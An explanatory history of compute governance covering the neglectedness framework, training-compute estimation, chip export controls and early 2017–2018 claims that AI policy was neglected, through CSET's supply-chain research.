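# Compute governance and the early claims that AI policy was neglected, 2014–2026

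## What neglectedness means and why computing power can be governed

Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", to reach the goals of AI policy. Large AI systems run on specialised chips, so a government that can see, allocate or withhold those chips has some influence over who builds such systems and how. Compute governance is part of AI governance, the wider study and practice of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI.

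Around 2017 and 2018, a few researchers argued that almost nobody was working on AI policy, especially policy for very capable future systems. By the end of 2023, the United States had restricted exports of AI chips to China and ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and compute governance had become a research field. Judging the early argument against those events takes care, because "almost nobody" can mean several things, and what one more person could have added depends on which is meant.

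### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The argument drew on a framework from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, chooses fields to fund by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others relative to its importance. Tractability is whether more resources can bring real progress.

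A quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the work of an organisation that gives careers advice. It splits the good that one extra person does into three factors:

good done per extra person = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra person)

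The factors, in order, are importance, tractability and neglectedness, and their intermediate units cancel when they are multiplied. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in the workforce from adding one person. If N people work on a problem, that increase is 1/N, which is 10% when N is 10 and 0.2% when N is 500.

To draw a conclusion about value from this, one has to assume that equal percentage increases in a field's size produce equal amounts of progress, which economists would call logarithmic returns. If total progress is k × ln N, where N is the number of people in the field and k is a constant, the next person adds about k/N. Going from 10 people to 11 adds roughly 0.095k, and going from 500 to 501 adds 0.002k, so the eleventh person adds nearly fifty times as much as the five-hundred-and-first. Ten recruits to the small field add as much as 500 recruits to the large one, since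 each group doubles the field it joins.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that returns to work on a problem of unknown difficulty should be roughly logarithmic. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, a sensible guess spreads over several orders of magnitude, so each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves it. In a separate essay, he reaches the same curve for a whole field of unrelated problems, provided that their difficulties also span orders of magnitude. In one of his spreadsheet examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people work on all of them in parallel. The marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of the marginal return after 200, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would give.

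Cotton-Barratt himself says the approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. This is a problem here because people mostly call a field neglected when it is just beginning. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that returns might even increase at very small scales. The factor of fifty is probably best read as "a good deal more" rather than a measurement.

A problem doesn't necessarily deserve more people just because few work on it. Few institutes work on the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is extremely hard. 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as placing little value on the people who would benefit.

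### Three choices behind every count

The value of N depends on whose work is counted. 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who consciously aim at the problem. This leaves out general biomedical research, which has probably produced most of the progress on ageing. The tractability estimate corrects for the omission, since doubling a small direct effort solves less when others have already done much of the work. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, concedes that "relevant" spending is also hard to define. Her estimate of $10–15 million a year for lead poisoning excludes private investment and basic research on how lead causes harm. In AI policy, the hard case is an official who drafts chip export rules for military reasons. That official affects AI policy a great deal but may not appear in any count of the field.

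How broadly the problem is defined matters for the same reason. "Policy for very capable future AI" has a smaller N than "AI policy", so it looks more neglected. The comparison is fair only if the estimate of importance also covers just the narrower problem.

How neglected a field is also depends on when it is measured. Philanthropic spending on lead exposure in poorer countries rose only from under $10 million a year to just over $11 million in 2023, so a slightly old figure is still roughly right. But a field that doubles every year goes from 10 people to 320 in five years, and the 1/N value of a newcomer falls by a factor of 32. The most useful kind of work also changes over time. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2014 that specialised research on a distant risk could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, since it may easily address the wrong problem. He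 thought early work that recruits others or corrects the field's direction could be worth ten times as much as later work.

The least obvious choice in measuring neglectedness is whether to count future work. In Cotton-Barratt's version of the 1/N rule, N is all the work that anyone will do before the world needs the solution. If people have done 10 worker-years of work in a field so far and will have done 500 by the deadline, an extra worker-year counts for 1/500, even if the field looks empty today. But early work can also attract later work, and Cotton-Barratt built a second model for that case. If a 1% boost now makes the field 1% larger at every later date, N is only the work done so far, and the extra worker-year counts for 1/10.

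He used both models to estimate whether extra work on AI safety does more good if it targets scenarios where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years or in 20 to 70 years. The inputs were median guesses from a handful of researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

- With future work fixed, the value of effort on the early scenarios relative to the later ones came to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. The three numbers are the relative likelihood of early arrival, the relative usefulness of work done now, and the tenfold larger total effort that the later problem would eventually receive.
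- With future work growing out of present work, the ratio came to 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, where 3 is the ratio of past work on the two problems. The preference had reversed.

Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. An author who supports a claim of neglect by dividing by the number of people working on a problem today is therefore assuming either that few others will join them or that others will join because of them.

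### Compute and how to count it

Data, algorithms and compute are the three technical inputs to an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that governments can act on compute more easily than on the other two. It argues in part that developers have reliably obtained more capable models by training with more compute.

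Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Writers use "FLOPs" for both, so they are easy to confuse.

A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, at about twice that cost. Six operations per parameter per token gives the rule that the European Commission (2025) includes in its guidelines for developers:

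training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and says it is almost 50 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

The rule suits dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so the calculation should use only their active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its compute is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high.

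What goes into the total is also partly a matter of convention. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples of artificial training text and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100 when working out whether a model crosses the threshold for stricter duties. The developer need not count the compute that trained a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Much of a small model's ability can therefore come from compute that is not included in its total. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%.

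### Four properties that make compute governable

Published data and algorithms can spread at almost no cost, and no authority can recall them. Chips are easier to govern because they are physical objects kept in buildings. Sastry and colleagues divide this advantage into four properties.

**Detectability.** Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. A unit of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Such facilities need permits and power connections, and most are easy to find on satellite images, though a determined builder could put one underground. An inspector also cannot tell just by seeing a data centre whether its machines are training an AI model or serving web pages.

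Computing power is **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Computing time that one customer uses is also unavailable to another. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

**Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory, but they have no comparable way to quantify a research team's talent. They can also calculate training compute from the hardware alone, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that makes about 10^23 FLOP.

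A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the most advanced manufacturing levels. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge compares this with nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use products on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule can cover them without affecting phones and game consoles.

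The argument depends largely on concentration, since a product that comes from a few factories is far easier to track or withhold. Concentration is also the property most open to change. The market shares above date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues note that Chinese firms had by then produced an advanced chip for Huawei's phones. Spreading training over many small sites would also make compute less detectable. The authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, concede that some specialised models could be dangerous with so little compute that tracking chips would not address the risk.

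### Export controls and compute thresholds

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Chips are listed by technical characteristics, and a seller must apply for a licence before shipping a listed chip to a restricted destination. BIS can refuse. The rule of October 7, 2022 cut Chinese organisations off from the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software for making them, with exceptions for consumer chips. Such a control depends on excludability and on the small number of suppliers, and it determines who can obtain the hardware, regardless of what they intend to compute on it.

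A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. The developer estimates whether a model will exceed it, often before training has finished. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, a developer above the threshold had to notify the federal government and share the results of safety tests. Under the EU's AI Act, it must notify the Commission, which can demand information, evaluate the model, require its recall and, from August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may lawfully cross the threshold, which serves to identify the few models that warrant a closer look before anyone can test the finished versions. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms also produce more capable models with the same amount of compute, so models below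 a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

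## 2014–2018: the claims that AI policy was neglected

The people who first called AI policy neglected were writing in 2017 and 2018, four to six years before the United States cut off China's access to advanced AI chips. They wrote mostly for readers deciding where to donate or which career to pursue. Their figures measure different things, dollars in one case and the staff of a single research group in another. None of these writers claimed that nobody was working on AI policy, although their figures are easy to misread that way when combined.

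### Money

The earliest and most careful count is in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Sebastian Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more capable than people ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. His total covers technical research on making such systems safe and "AI strategy", an early name for AI governance.

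In 2014 almost all of this work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which spent $1.75 million between them. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. By then more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area. Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called this a very loose guess.

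Strategy budgets grew by only about 20% in 2016, while funding for AI safety as a whole doubled, so strategy's share of the total fell by about two-fifths. By the 1/N rule, an extra dollar for the whole field was worth half as much as a year earlier, but an extra dollar for strategy kept about 83% of its value. Farquhar suspected that non-technical work lagged because it is harder to specify and harder to train people for, and he suggested that a university might set up a master's or doctoral course. He also expected a gap in guidance for policy-makers on long-run strategy.

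Farquhar himself explained that spending is a rough measure of effort. He costed each company researcher at $300,000 a year, so someone who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would add about ten times as much to the total, perhaps for the same work. Several key researchers did move to OpenAI or Google DeepMind in 2016, so part of the doubling was a rise in pay. Some of the new strategy groups, including one at Yale on the global politics of AI, paid low salaries or none and added little to the total. The true gap in growth between technical and strategic work was probably smaller than the gap in spending growth, which was 100% against 20%.

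Farquhar included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out to him. He left out near-term AI policy, along with anyone who worked on auditing, transparency or software verification for reasons other than AI safety. He noticed that many people outside the AI safety community were moving into near-term policy, though they had so far produced little.

### People

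In June 2017, Miles Brundage of FHI divided AI policy into short-term and long-term issues in a careers guide for 80,000 Hours, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017). Short-term issues included liability for driverless cars, biased algorithms and automated surveillance. Long-term issues were those that would arise only, or much more acutely, once AI was far more advanced. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy was about highly capable future systems, and concluded that long-term AI policy was much more neglected.

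He gave no figures behind the estimate, and the 1/N rule requires a number of people, not a percentage. A tenth of the people working on AI policy would be 200 if the total were 2,000, but 30 if it were 300. A share can also shrink while the number of people rises, which may well have been happening, since Brundage described the near-term work as growing faster. 80,000 Hours has since edited the guide, which now cites an overview from 2022, but it still contains a remark that OpenAI didn't exist two years earlier, which shows that much of the 2017 text survives.

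Brundage conceded that the line between short-term and long-term policy was not very solid, since some "long-term" issues might arrive early. It is also unclear which side a chip export rule would have fallen on. He put autonomous weapons under short-term policy and named the US National Security Council as a place to work on either kind, so an official there who worried about a rival's military AI could have been in the 10% or the 90%.

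An exchange in an appendix to the guide suggests how small the field was. Brundage asked Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at Open Philanthropy, for three people who might supervise a doctorate in AI policy. Beckstead replied that he didn't know many and named only Allan Dafoe.

Dafoe was a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at FHI. In Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an 80,000 Hours podcast published on 18 May 2018, he said that "almost a dozen of us" were working on the governance problem there. The conversation probably dates from 2017, because he spoke of "2017 AI" as the current technology. His figure covers one group and leaves out the researchers at Cambridge, the policy staff of the AI companies and everybody in government.

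On 27 August 2018, Dafoe published *AI Governance*, a long list of open research questions for the new field. He wrote in the abstract that leaders of governments and firms were asking for policy guidance while "scholarly attention to the AI revolution remains negligible". He can't have meant that no research existed, since the document has over a hundred footnotes, many of them to recent work on AI and jobs, war or law. "Negligible" makes more sense relative to the stakes, which he thought might dwarf other global concerns. Someone who expects AI to have smaller effects could find the same literature adequate.

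Dafoe also attributed the neglect to the fact that the risks of advanced AI fall largely on other countries and later generations, so no single actor has enough reason to deal with them. By 80,000 Hours' test, neglect for that reason is a good sign for a newcomer. He added that a question is more likely to be neglected if the answer doesn't directly add to some actor's profit or power. This implies that a measure that gives one state an advantage over another should not stay neglected for long, though Dafoe didn't apply the point to hardware.

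The 80,000 Hours career review *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* estimated that perhaps 20–50 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety, while "only a handful" worked on strategic issues or on AI policy with a long-term perspective. The review set aside nearer-term policy, such as rules for self-driving cars, where it said a good deal of work was already going on.

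This comparison is hard to date, but the earliest firm date for its wording is November 2021. A mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum dates *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* to 9 November 2021, yet the review mentions that Dafoe's old centre was hiring "as of December 2021", so somebody edited the text after posting it. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.)

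The numbers are probably older than that and likely date from 2018, though this is unproven. 80,000 Hours published *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* on 12 August 2018, and a forum post, *These are the world's highest impact career paths*, announced the ten "priority paths" the article recommended. The review may have begun as an entry on that list. The technical figure of 20–50 would also fit a 2018 origin. Farquhar's rough staff numbers for MIRI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain at the end of 2016 add up to about a dozen, not counting academics, and a field of that size could plausibly have grown to 20–50 by 2018.

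If the sentence does go back to 2018, its reappearance in 2021 only repeats the earlier estimate. A reader in 2021 would naturally have taken it as a description of that year, and anyone collecting claims of neglect would have counted the same estimate twice. Other parts of the same review suggest a larger field. According to *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a researcher had until recently needed to become one of the top 30 or so people in the field to get in at all, and some organisations had since begun to recruit junior staff. That implies more than a handful of people, and Dafoe's group alone had more than a handful by the time of his interview.

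The argument depends heavily on which number is used. If "a handful" means five, one more person enlarges the field by 20%. With Dafoe's dozen the increase is about 8%, and with 30 people it is about 3%. Someone who still assumed five in 2021 could have overstated a newcomer's proportional contribution sixfold.

In 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), leaders of effective altruism organisations named government and policy experts among the people their community would most need. Their answer was about policy in general, and a shortage inside one movement is weak evidence of how many people worked on AI policy outside it.

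All of these statements come from a small circle. Brundage and Dafoe both worked at FHI. Brundage thanked Farquhar, Dafoe, Beckstead and Robert Wiblin in his guide, and Dafoe thanked Brundage and Cotton-Barratt. Wiblin interviewed both Brundage and Dafoe for 80,000 Hours. They were well placed to know how small their field was, but they also wanted others to join it. Because they belonged to the same circle, their agreement is little better evidence than a single observation. None of them set out to count the officials and defence analysts who were thinking about AI for their own reasons.

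### Who would join, and when governments would matter

Cotton-Barratt's two models differ in how they treat the work that others will do later, and Dafoe expected others to do a great deal. He told Wiblin and Harris that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years earlier. At a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, a doctoral student and their supervisor reportedly each discovered that the other was interested in AI safety, which neither had dared to mention. By the next conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, AI safety had research agendas and teams at the top laboratories. Dafoe thought that strategy would probably have a "much more substantial research community" within two years.

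His description fits the model in which early work attracts later work, so dividing by a dozen was probably close to right. His group was still struggling to create a way for people to enter the field. He gave the highest priority to what his colleague Carrick Flynn called disentangling research, which means working out what the problems are so that other people can start on them. He admitted that this was hard to do at scale.

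This is also why he advised newcomers not to look for the most neglected problem. Nobody yet knew which problems were central, or which of them one person could solve separately from the rest. To match people of varied backgrounds with varied problems, he suggested that they read widely, ask where their own training gave them an advantage, and pick a self-contained project, such as a case study of the failed attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control, or a model of a technology race. In his agenda, Dafoe did tell researchers to favour important, tractable and neglected questions, but he then offered the simpler rule of starting with whatever interested them most. He used neglectedness to argue for the field as a whole, but relied on it much less when choosing problems within it.

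There was also a shortage of jobs. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (6 June 2017), Wiblin said that he often met very able people who wanted to do this work but found few groups that were hiring. Brundage replied that technical AI safety had looked the same about three years earlier, when worries about finding work had put off some graduate students, and that jobs had followed. He recommended working in a related area in the meantime. When there are few employers and they have no vacancies, one more applicant adds much less than the 1/N rule suggests.

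Brundage wrote in the guide that governments are typically not at the cutting edge of new policy ideas, at least on long-term AI policy, though he thought this could change as people came to appreciate what AI meant for security and the economy. He also expected it to be years before practice, as opposed to research, became especially critical in long-term AI policy, so people without credentials could spend a few years learning. He ranked advocacy below research for the time being because there were few good proposals to advocate.

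Brundage told Wiblin that there was a lot of discussion of AI in Washington but not much institution building. President Trump had not yet nominated a director for the White House science office, and a new congressional caucus on AI was focusing on the future of work. Brundage wanted governments to hire some people who understood AI, which he thought would be an easy improvement. He was wary of asking for more, because a government that took the lead might do so to get ahead of its rivals, which could make an arms race worse.

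He did expect countries to increasingly treat leadership in AI as a national security issue. He also wrote in the guide that AI policy had too few experts from security and intelligence. BIS issued the US chip rule a little over five years later.

### How much of this concerned compute

All of the longer texts mention computing power, mostly as a driver of AI progress. In the guide, Brundage raised it in relation to computer security, asking whether hackers and institutions with sensitive data were in a "computing power arms race", and whether governments should pay or require the institutions to obtain more of it. Such a policy would distribute compute more widely, whereas an export control withholds it.

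Brundage came much closer to compute governance in an aside to Wiblin. He had been describing how competing developers might skimp on safety to keep their lead, and he wanted an arrangement that each would join out of self-interest. In his sketch, developers would have to accept safety monitoring and follow certain best practices to get the latest breakthroughs or computing power, and those that refused would fall behind. He said twice that he had not worked the idea out.

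The sketch depends on excludability, but it leaves open who would withhold the chips and how monitors would learn what the chips were computing. It also describes a bargain among AI developers, with no role for chipmakers or export offices. Later in the interview, Brundage called it fortunate that computing power, talent and skill were concentrated in fairly few organisations, because a few actors might agree to be cautious in the last stages of development. He was referring to concentration among the users of chips, whereas the export controls that followed relied on concentration among the makers of chips and of the machines that produce them.

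Dafoe drew a discouraging lesson from the nuclear comparison. After the Second World War, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report identified which steps in producing nuclear energy were intrinsically dangerous, so that an international body could control the sites where they took place. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that AI offered no such separation, because people can often use a powerful system built for a harmless task to do harm. That is true of what AI systems do, but he didn't ask whether an authority could control the hardware instead. He discussed computing power in the interview to explain how fast change might come. Training a system takes vastly more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first general AI could use the same machines to run perhaps 10 million copies.

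In the 2018 agenda's section on technical inputs, Dafoe listed computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the likely ingredients of AI progress. He asked whether researchers could measure which organisations and countries held them, and noted that China was poorly understood. He wrote that the computing speed a dollar buys had recently been doubling every three to five years, while the compute used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous five years, a figure he took from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI.

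Doubling every 3.5 months for five years gives about 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000 times. The price trend accounts for a factor of two or three over that period. If both trends are right, developers were making their training runs larger almost entirely by spending more on them and using more chips for longer. This would matter later because large clusters are expensive and conspicuous. Dafoe's purpose was forecasting, but he also asked how quickly an actor could buy such inputs and how easily a latecomer could leapfrog the leaders.

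Elsewhere in the agenda, he described compute as a source of danger. A new algorithm might suddenly make use of a large stock of existing chips, which he called hardware overhang, or an aggressive actor might seize unsecured computers. He also counted compute among the things that safety work would need.

Dafoe briefly mentioned restricting compute in the section on international security. He asked about models for "completely or partially closing AI research or assets (like compute)", and about the legal and other tools that a state could use to control AI companies. The two works he cited at that point are both about openness in AI development. He argued that if close races are the dangerous ones, it might be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. When he asked how a leading team could keep its lead, his example was secrecy about research. In the section on economics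 he asked, without answering, what steps the United States could and would take to reinforce its own lead; the October 2022 rule was one such step.

Dafoe also listed six conditions that make international cooperation more likely, and judged that AI looked unpromising on four of them, including that others can easily and quickly verify compliance. He hoped for "creative technical possibilities" that would help. The strongest institution he considered followed a 1940s proposal for an Atomic Development Authority, which would itself have held the dangerous materials. For AI, he took this to mean an international body with a monopoly on developing the technology, and he did not suggest that it hold chips as the Authority would have held uranium. He cited a 2018 paper on hardware, Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, in a footnote to the part on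 measuring inputs.

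## 2018–2022: the first research on chips as a tool of AI policy

The hardware paper that Dafoe mentioned only in a footnote had come out in March 2018, five months before his agenda. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) complained that most writing on AI and society mentioned computing power only as something that had grown and made recent progress possible. One of his examples was a 2016 White House report, which named more powerful computers in passing as one of three causes of the AI boom. Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, thought it also mattered which chips people used, where they used them and who made them.

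Hwang's argument about geography depends on the difference between training a model and inference, which means running the finished model to get an answer. He expected training to stay in a fairly small number of central facilities, controlled by whoever could afford to own or rent them, because it takes so much computation. In 2018 both training and inference ran mostly on graphics processors, which suit AI because they do many identical calculations at once. Newer chips built for narrower tasks were faster and used less power, so inference could spread to devices such as phones and cameras, which might soon run models on their own.

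Hwang saw both benefits and risks in running models on devices. A phone that sorts its owner's photographs itself does not have to send them to a company. But small cameras could also recognise people in places with poor connections, and a criminal who no longer needed a cloud provider would avoid the one company able to notice the misuse and cut off the service. If a manufacturer hard-wires a model into a chip, fixing a flaw may mean replacing the chip. Hwang thought this might push regulators to place more duties on developers before their models spread. Compute thresholds follow much the same reasoning, since they apply during training.

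The prediction about inference has held up less well. The engineer and compute researcher Lennart Heim later called Hwang's paper a good overview but "a bit outdated". Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list* also includes company estimates that inference made up 60% of machine-learning computing at Google and 90% at Amazon's cloud business. Much of this inference was therefore still running in data centres, where a provider can in principle see who the customer is.

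Hwang also pointed out that governments already saw the chip supply chain as a security matter, so their trade and industrial policy would directly affect the machinery that AI needs. Two months later, Amodei and Hernandez measured how fast that need was growing. For OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), they estimated the training compute of well-known systems that had used a lot of it for their time and had published enough detail. Between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, the figure Dafoe used, as a quotation in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) shows.)

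Over the same period, Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given about a sevenfold increase. Growth in training compute has since slowed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time means more than elevenfold growth a year. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different sets of systems. OpenAI also observed that compute is "unusually quantifiable", while algorithms and data are difficult to track. This became one of the main arguments for governing compute.

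### A think tank for security and technology

Detailed proposals for controlling chips came mostly from a new think tank in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET started with a five-year, $55 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency.

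The grant averaged $11 million a year, slightly more than Farquhar's loose forecast of $10.5 million for all spending on AI safety and strategy in 2017. But Farquhar counted only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, so he might not have counted most of CSET's work. By his definition, long-term AI strategy could have looked almost as neglected after the grant as before it.

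Matheny also claimed at the launch that AI policy was neglected. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, he said that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown "much faster than the supply". He was comparing the supply of analysis with demand from policymakers, whereas Dafoe had compared it with the stakes. Matheny had an obvious interest in saying so, but his remark suggests that officials were already looking for advice.

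Open Philanthropy had doubts about its own grant to CSET. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its staff wrote that it might be too early to give useful advice on such a poorly understood technology, and that drawing attention to AI and security could lead to harmful early regulation. They also thought that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could make an arms race worse. Yet CSET's chip papers were largely about preserving a technological lead.

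### Why the machines came first

Saif Khan wrote or co-wrote most of those papers. In December 2019, Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*, identified photolithography equipment, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines. Khan and his co-authors developed the argument over the following year or so, and it runs roughly like this:

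1. Cutting-edge AI needs recent chips. The industry labels each generation of chips by a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller is newer. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, estimated that chips from generations before 45 nm were about 25 times as costly for the same work as the latest 5 nm chips.
2. Very few companies can make them. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 chipmakers with current or planned capacity at 180 nm or below, the leading technology of 1999, and three at 5 nm. A factory at the leading edge cost more than $10 billion.
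3. The factories depend on machines from three countries. Equipment accounts for up to 80% of the cost of building a factory, and firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the market. China made about 2%.
4. China was unlikely to replace those machines soon. Its top chipmaker, SMIC, was about half a decade behind even with subsidies worth over 40% of its revenue, compared with 1–3% at the three leading firms. One state fund had put only 8% of its first $12.7 billion into equipment and materials.

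Carrick Flynn, Dafoe's colleague and the advocate of disentangling research, co-wrote the 2020 paper, though it addressed a much better-defined problem.

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) then estimated market shares for the whole chain. Making a single chip can take more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings. The allies in the table are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe. Most of the data are from 2019.

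| Part of the supply chain | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 96% | about 3% | under 1% |
| Chip design | 47% | 45% | 5% |
| Machines for chip factories | 44% | about 54% | 1% |
| Chip factories | 33% | 59% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 28% | 54% | 14% |
| Whole chain, by value | 39% | 53% | 6% |

The United States could act almost alone on design software, but it made none of the most advanced lithography machines and depended on the Netherlands and Japan for those. The shares are based on where companies have their headquarters, and many American firms had large operations in China, so a government's practical control was probably weaker than the table suggests.

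### What they recommended and what they warned against

Khan and Flynn wanted the three equipment-making countries to stop selling China lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nm or below. These exports needed a licence, but officials usually granted one. The Dutch government had already declined in 2019 to renew ASML's licence to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. Without new machines, China would have to keep importing advanced chips, and the governments of the countries that made them could decide which buyers to refuse.

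They wanted to keep chips from China's military and surveillance apparatus but still allow sales to China for peaceful commercial purposes, partly because a Chinese firm that can't buy foreign chips will pay a Chinese factory to make them. In 2021 Khan added that private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with $15 billion a year in state subsidies to China's chip industry. He warned that broad controls on chips could irreparably harm American chipmakers.

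The US rule of October 2022 departed from this advice by restricting AI chips for civilian buyers as well. Khan's warning about revenue applies less to this rule, because it concerned chips in general and data-centre AI chips were a tiny part of the market. His point about pushing buyers towards domestic factories applies to AI chips just as much.

It was harder to choose the oldest chip generation that the equipment controls should cover. Khan compared four cut-offs. The middle column shows how much more the best chips outside the controls would cost than 5 nm chips for the same work, and the last column shows Chinese spending on the affected machines.

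| Controls cover | Relative cost of the best uncontrolled chips | Projected Chinese market for the machines, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm and below | under 2 times | none |

In theory, a cut-off at 45 nm does the most damage. Khan and Flynn calculated that it could reduce China's share of world chip capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%. But they assumed that China would lose every factory at or below the cut-off, including those it had already equipped. By 2021 Khan called it more speculative that China might be unable to repair its existing machines. He rated the 45 nm cut-off only moderately effective in the near term, because SMIC already had plenty of capacity at 45 nm, and thought that a cut-off at 28 nm or 16 nm would work for longer.

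He also considered which machines the controls should cover. Controls on lithography alone would be simple, because each type of lithography machine corresponds closely to certain generations of chips, and a factory can't use its other machines without it. But they would also let China concentrate its subsidies on one problem. The Chinese firm SMEE had reportedly built a 90 nm machine and planned a 28 nm one, though CSET expected China to take at least a decade to build commercial extreme-ultraviolet machines. If the United States also restricted its own etching and inspection tools, China would have to replace all of these machines at once, and the Dutch and Japanese would see American firms sharing the cost.

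Khan repeatedly warned against acting alone. Customers who only fear a refusal may switch to suppliers elsewhere, and American satellite controls had given companies a reason to move work abroad. He proposed a new forum of chip-producing countries and public research funding equal to companies' lost profits. He treated restrictions on design software and chip designs as a fallback in case equipment controls failed, because these restrictions could hurt American firms and Chinese users could pirate the software. He did not think governments should use any of these controls for purely economic ends.

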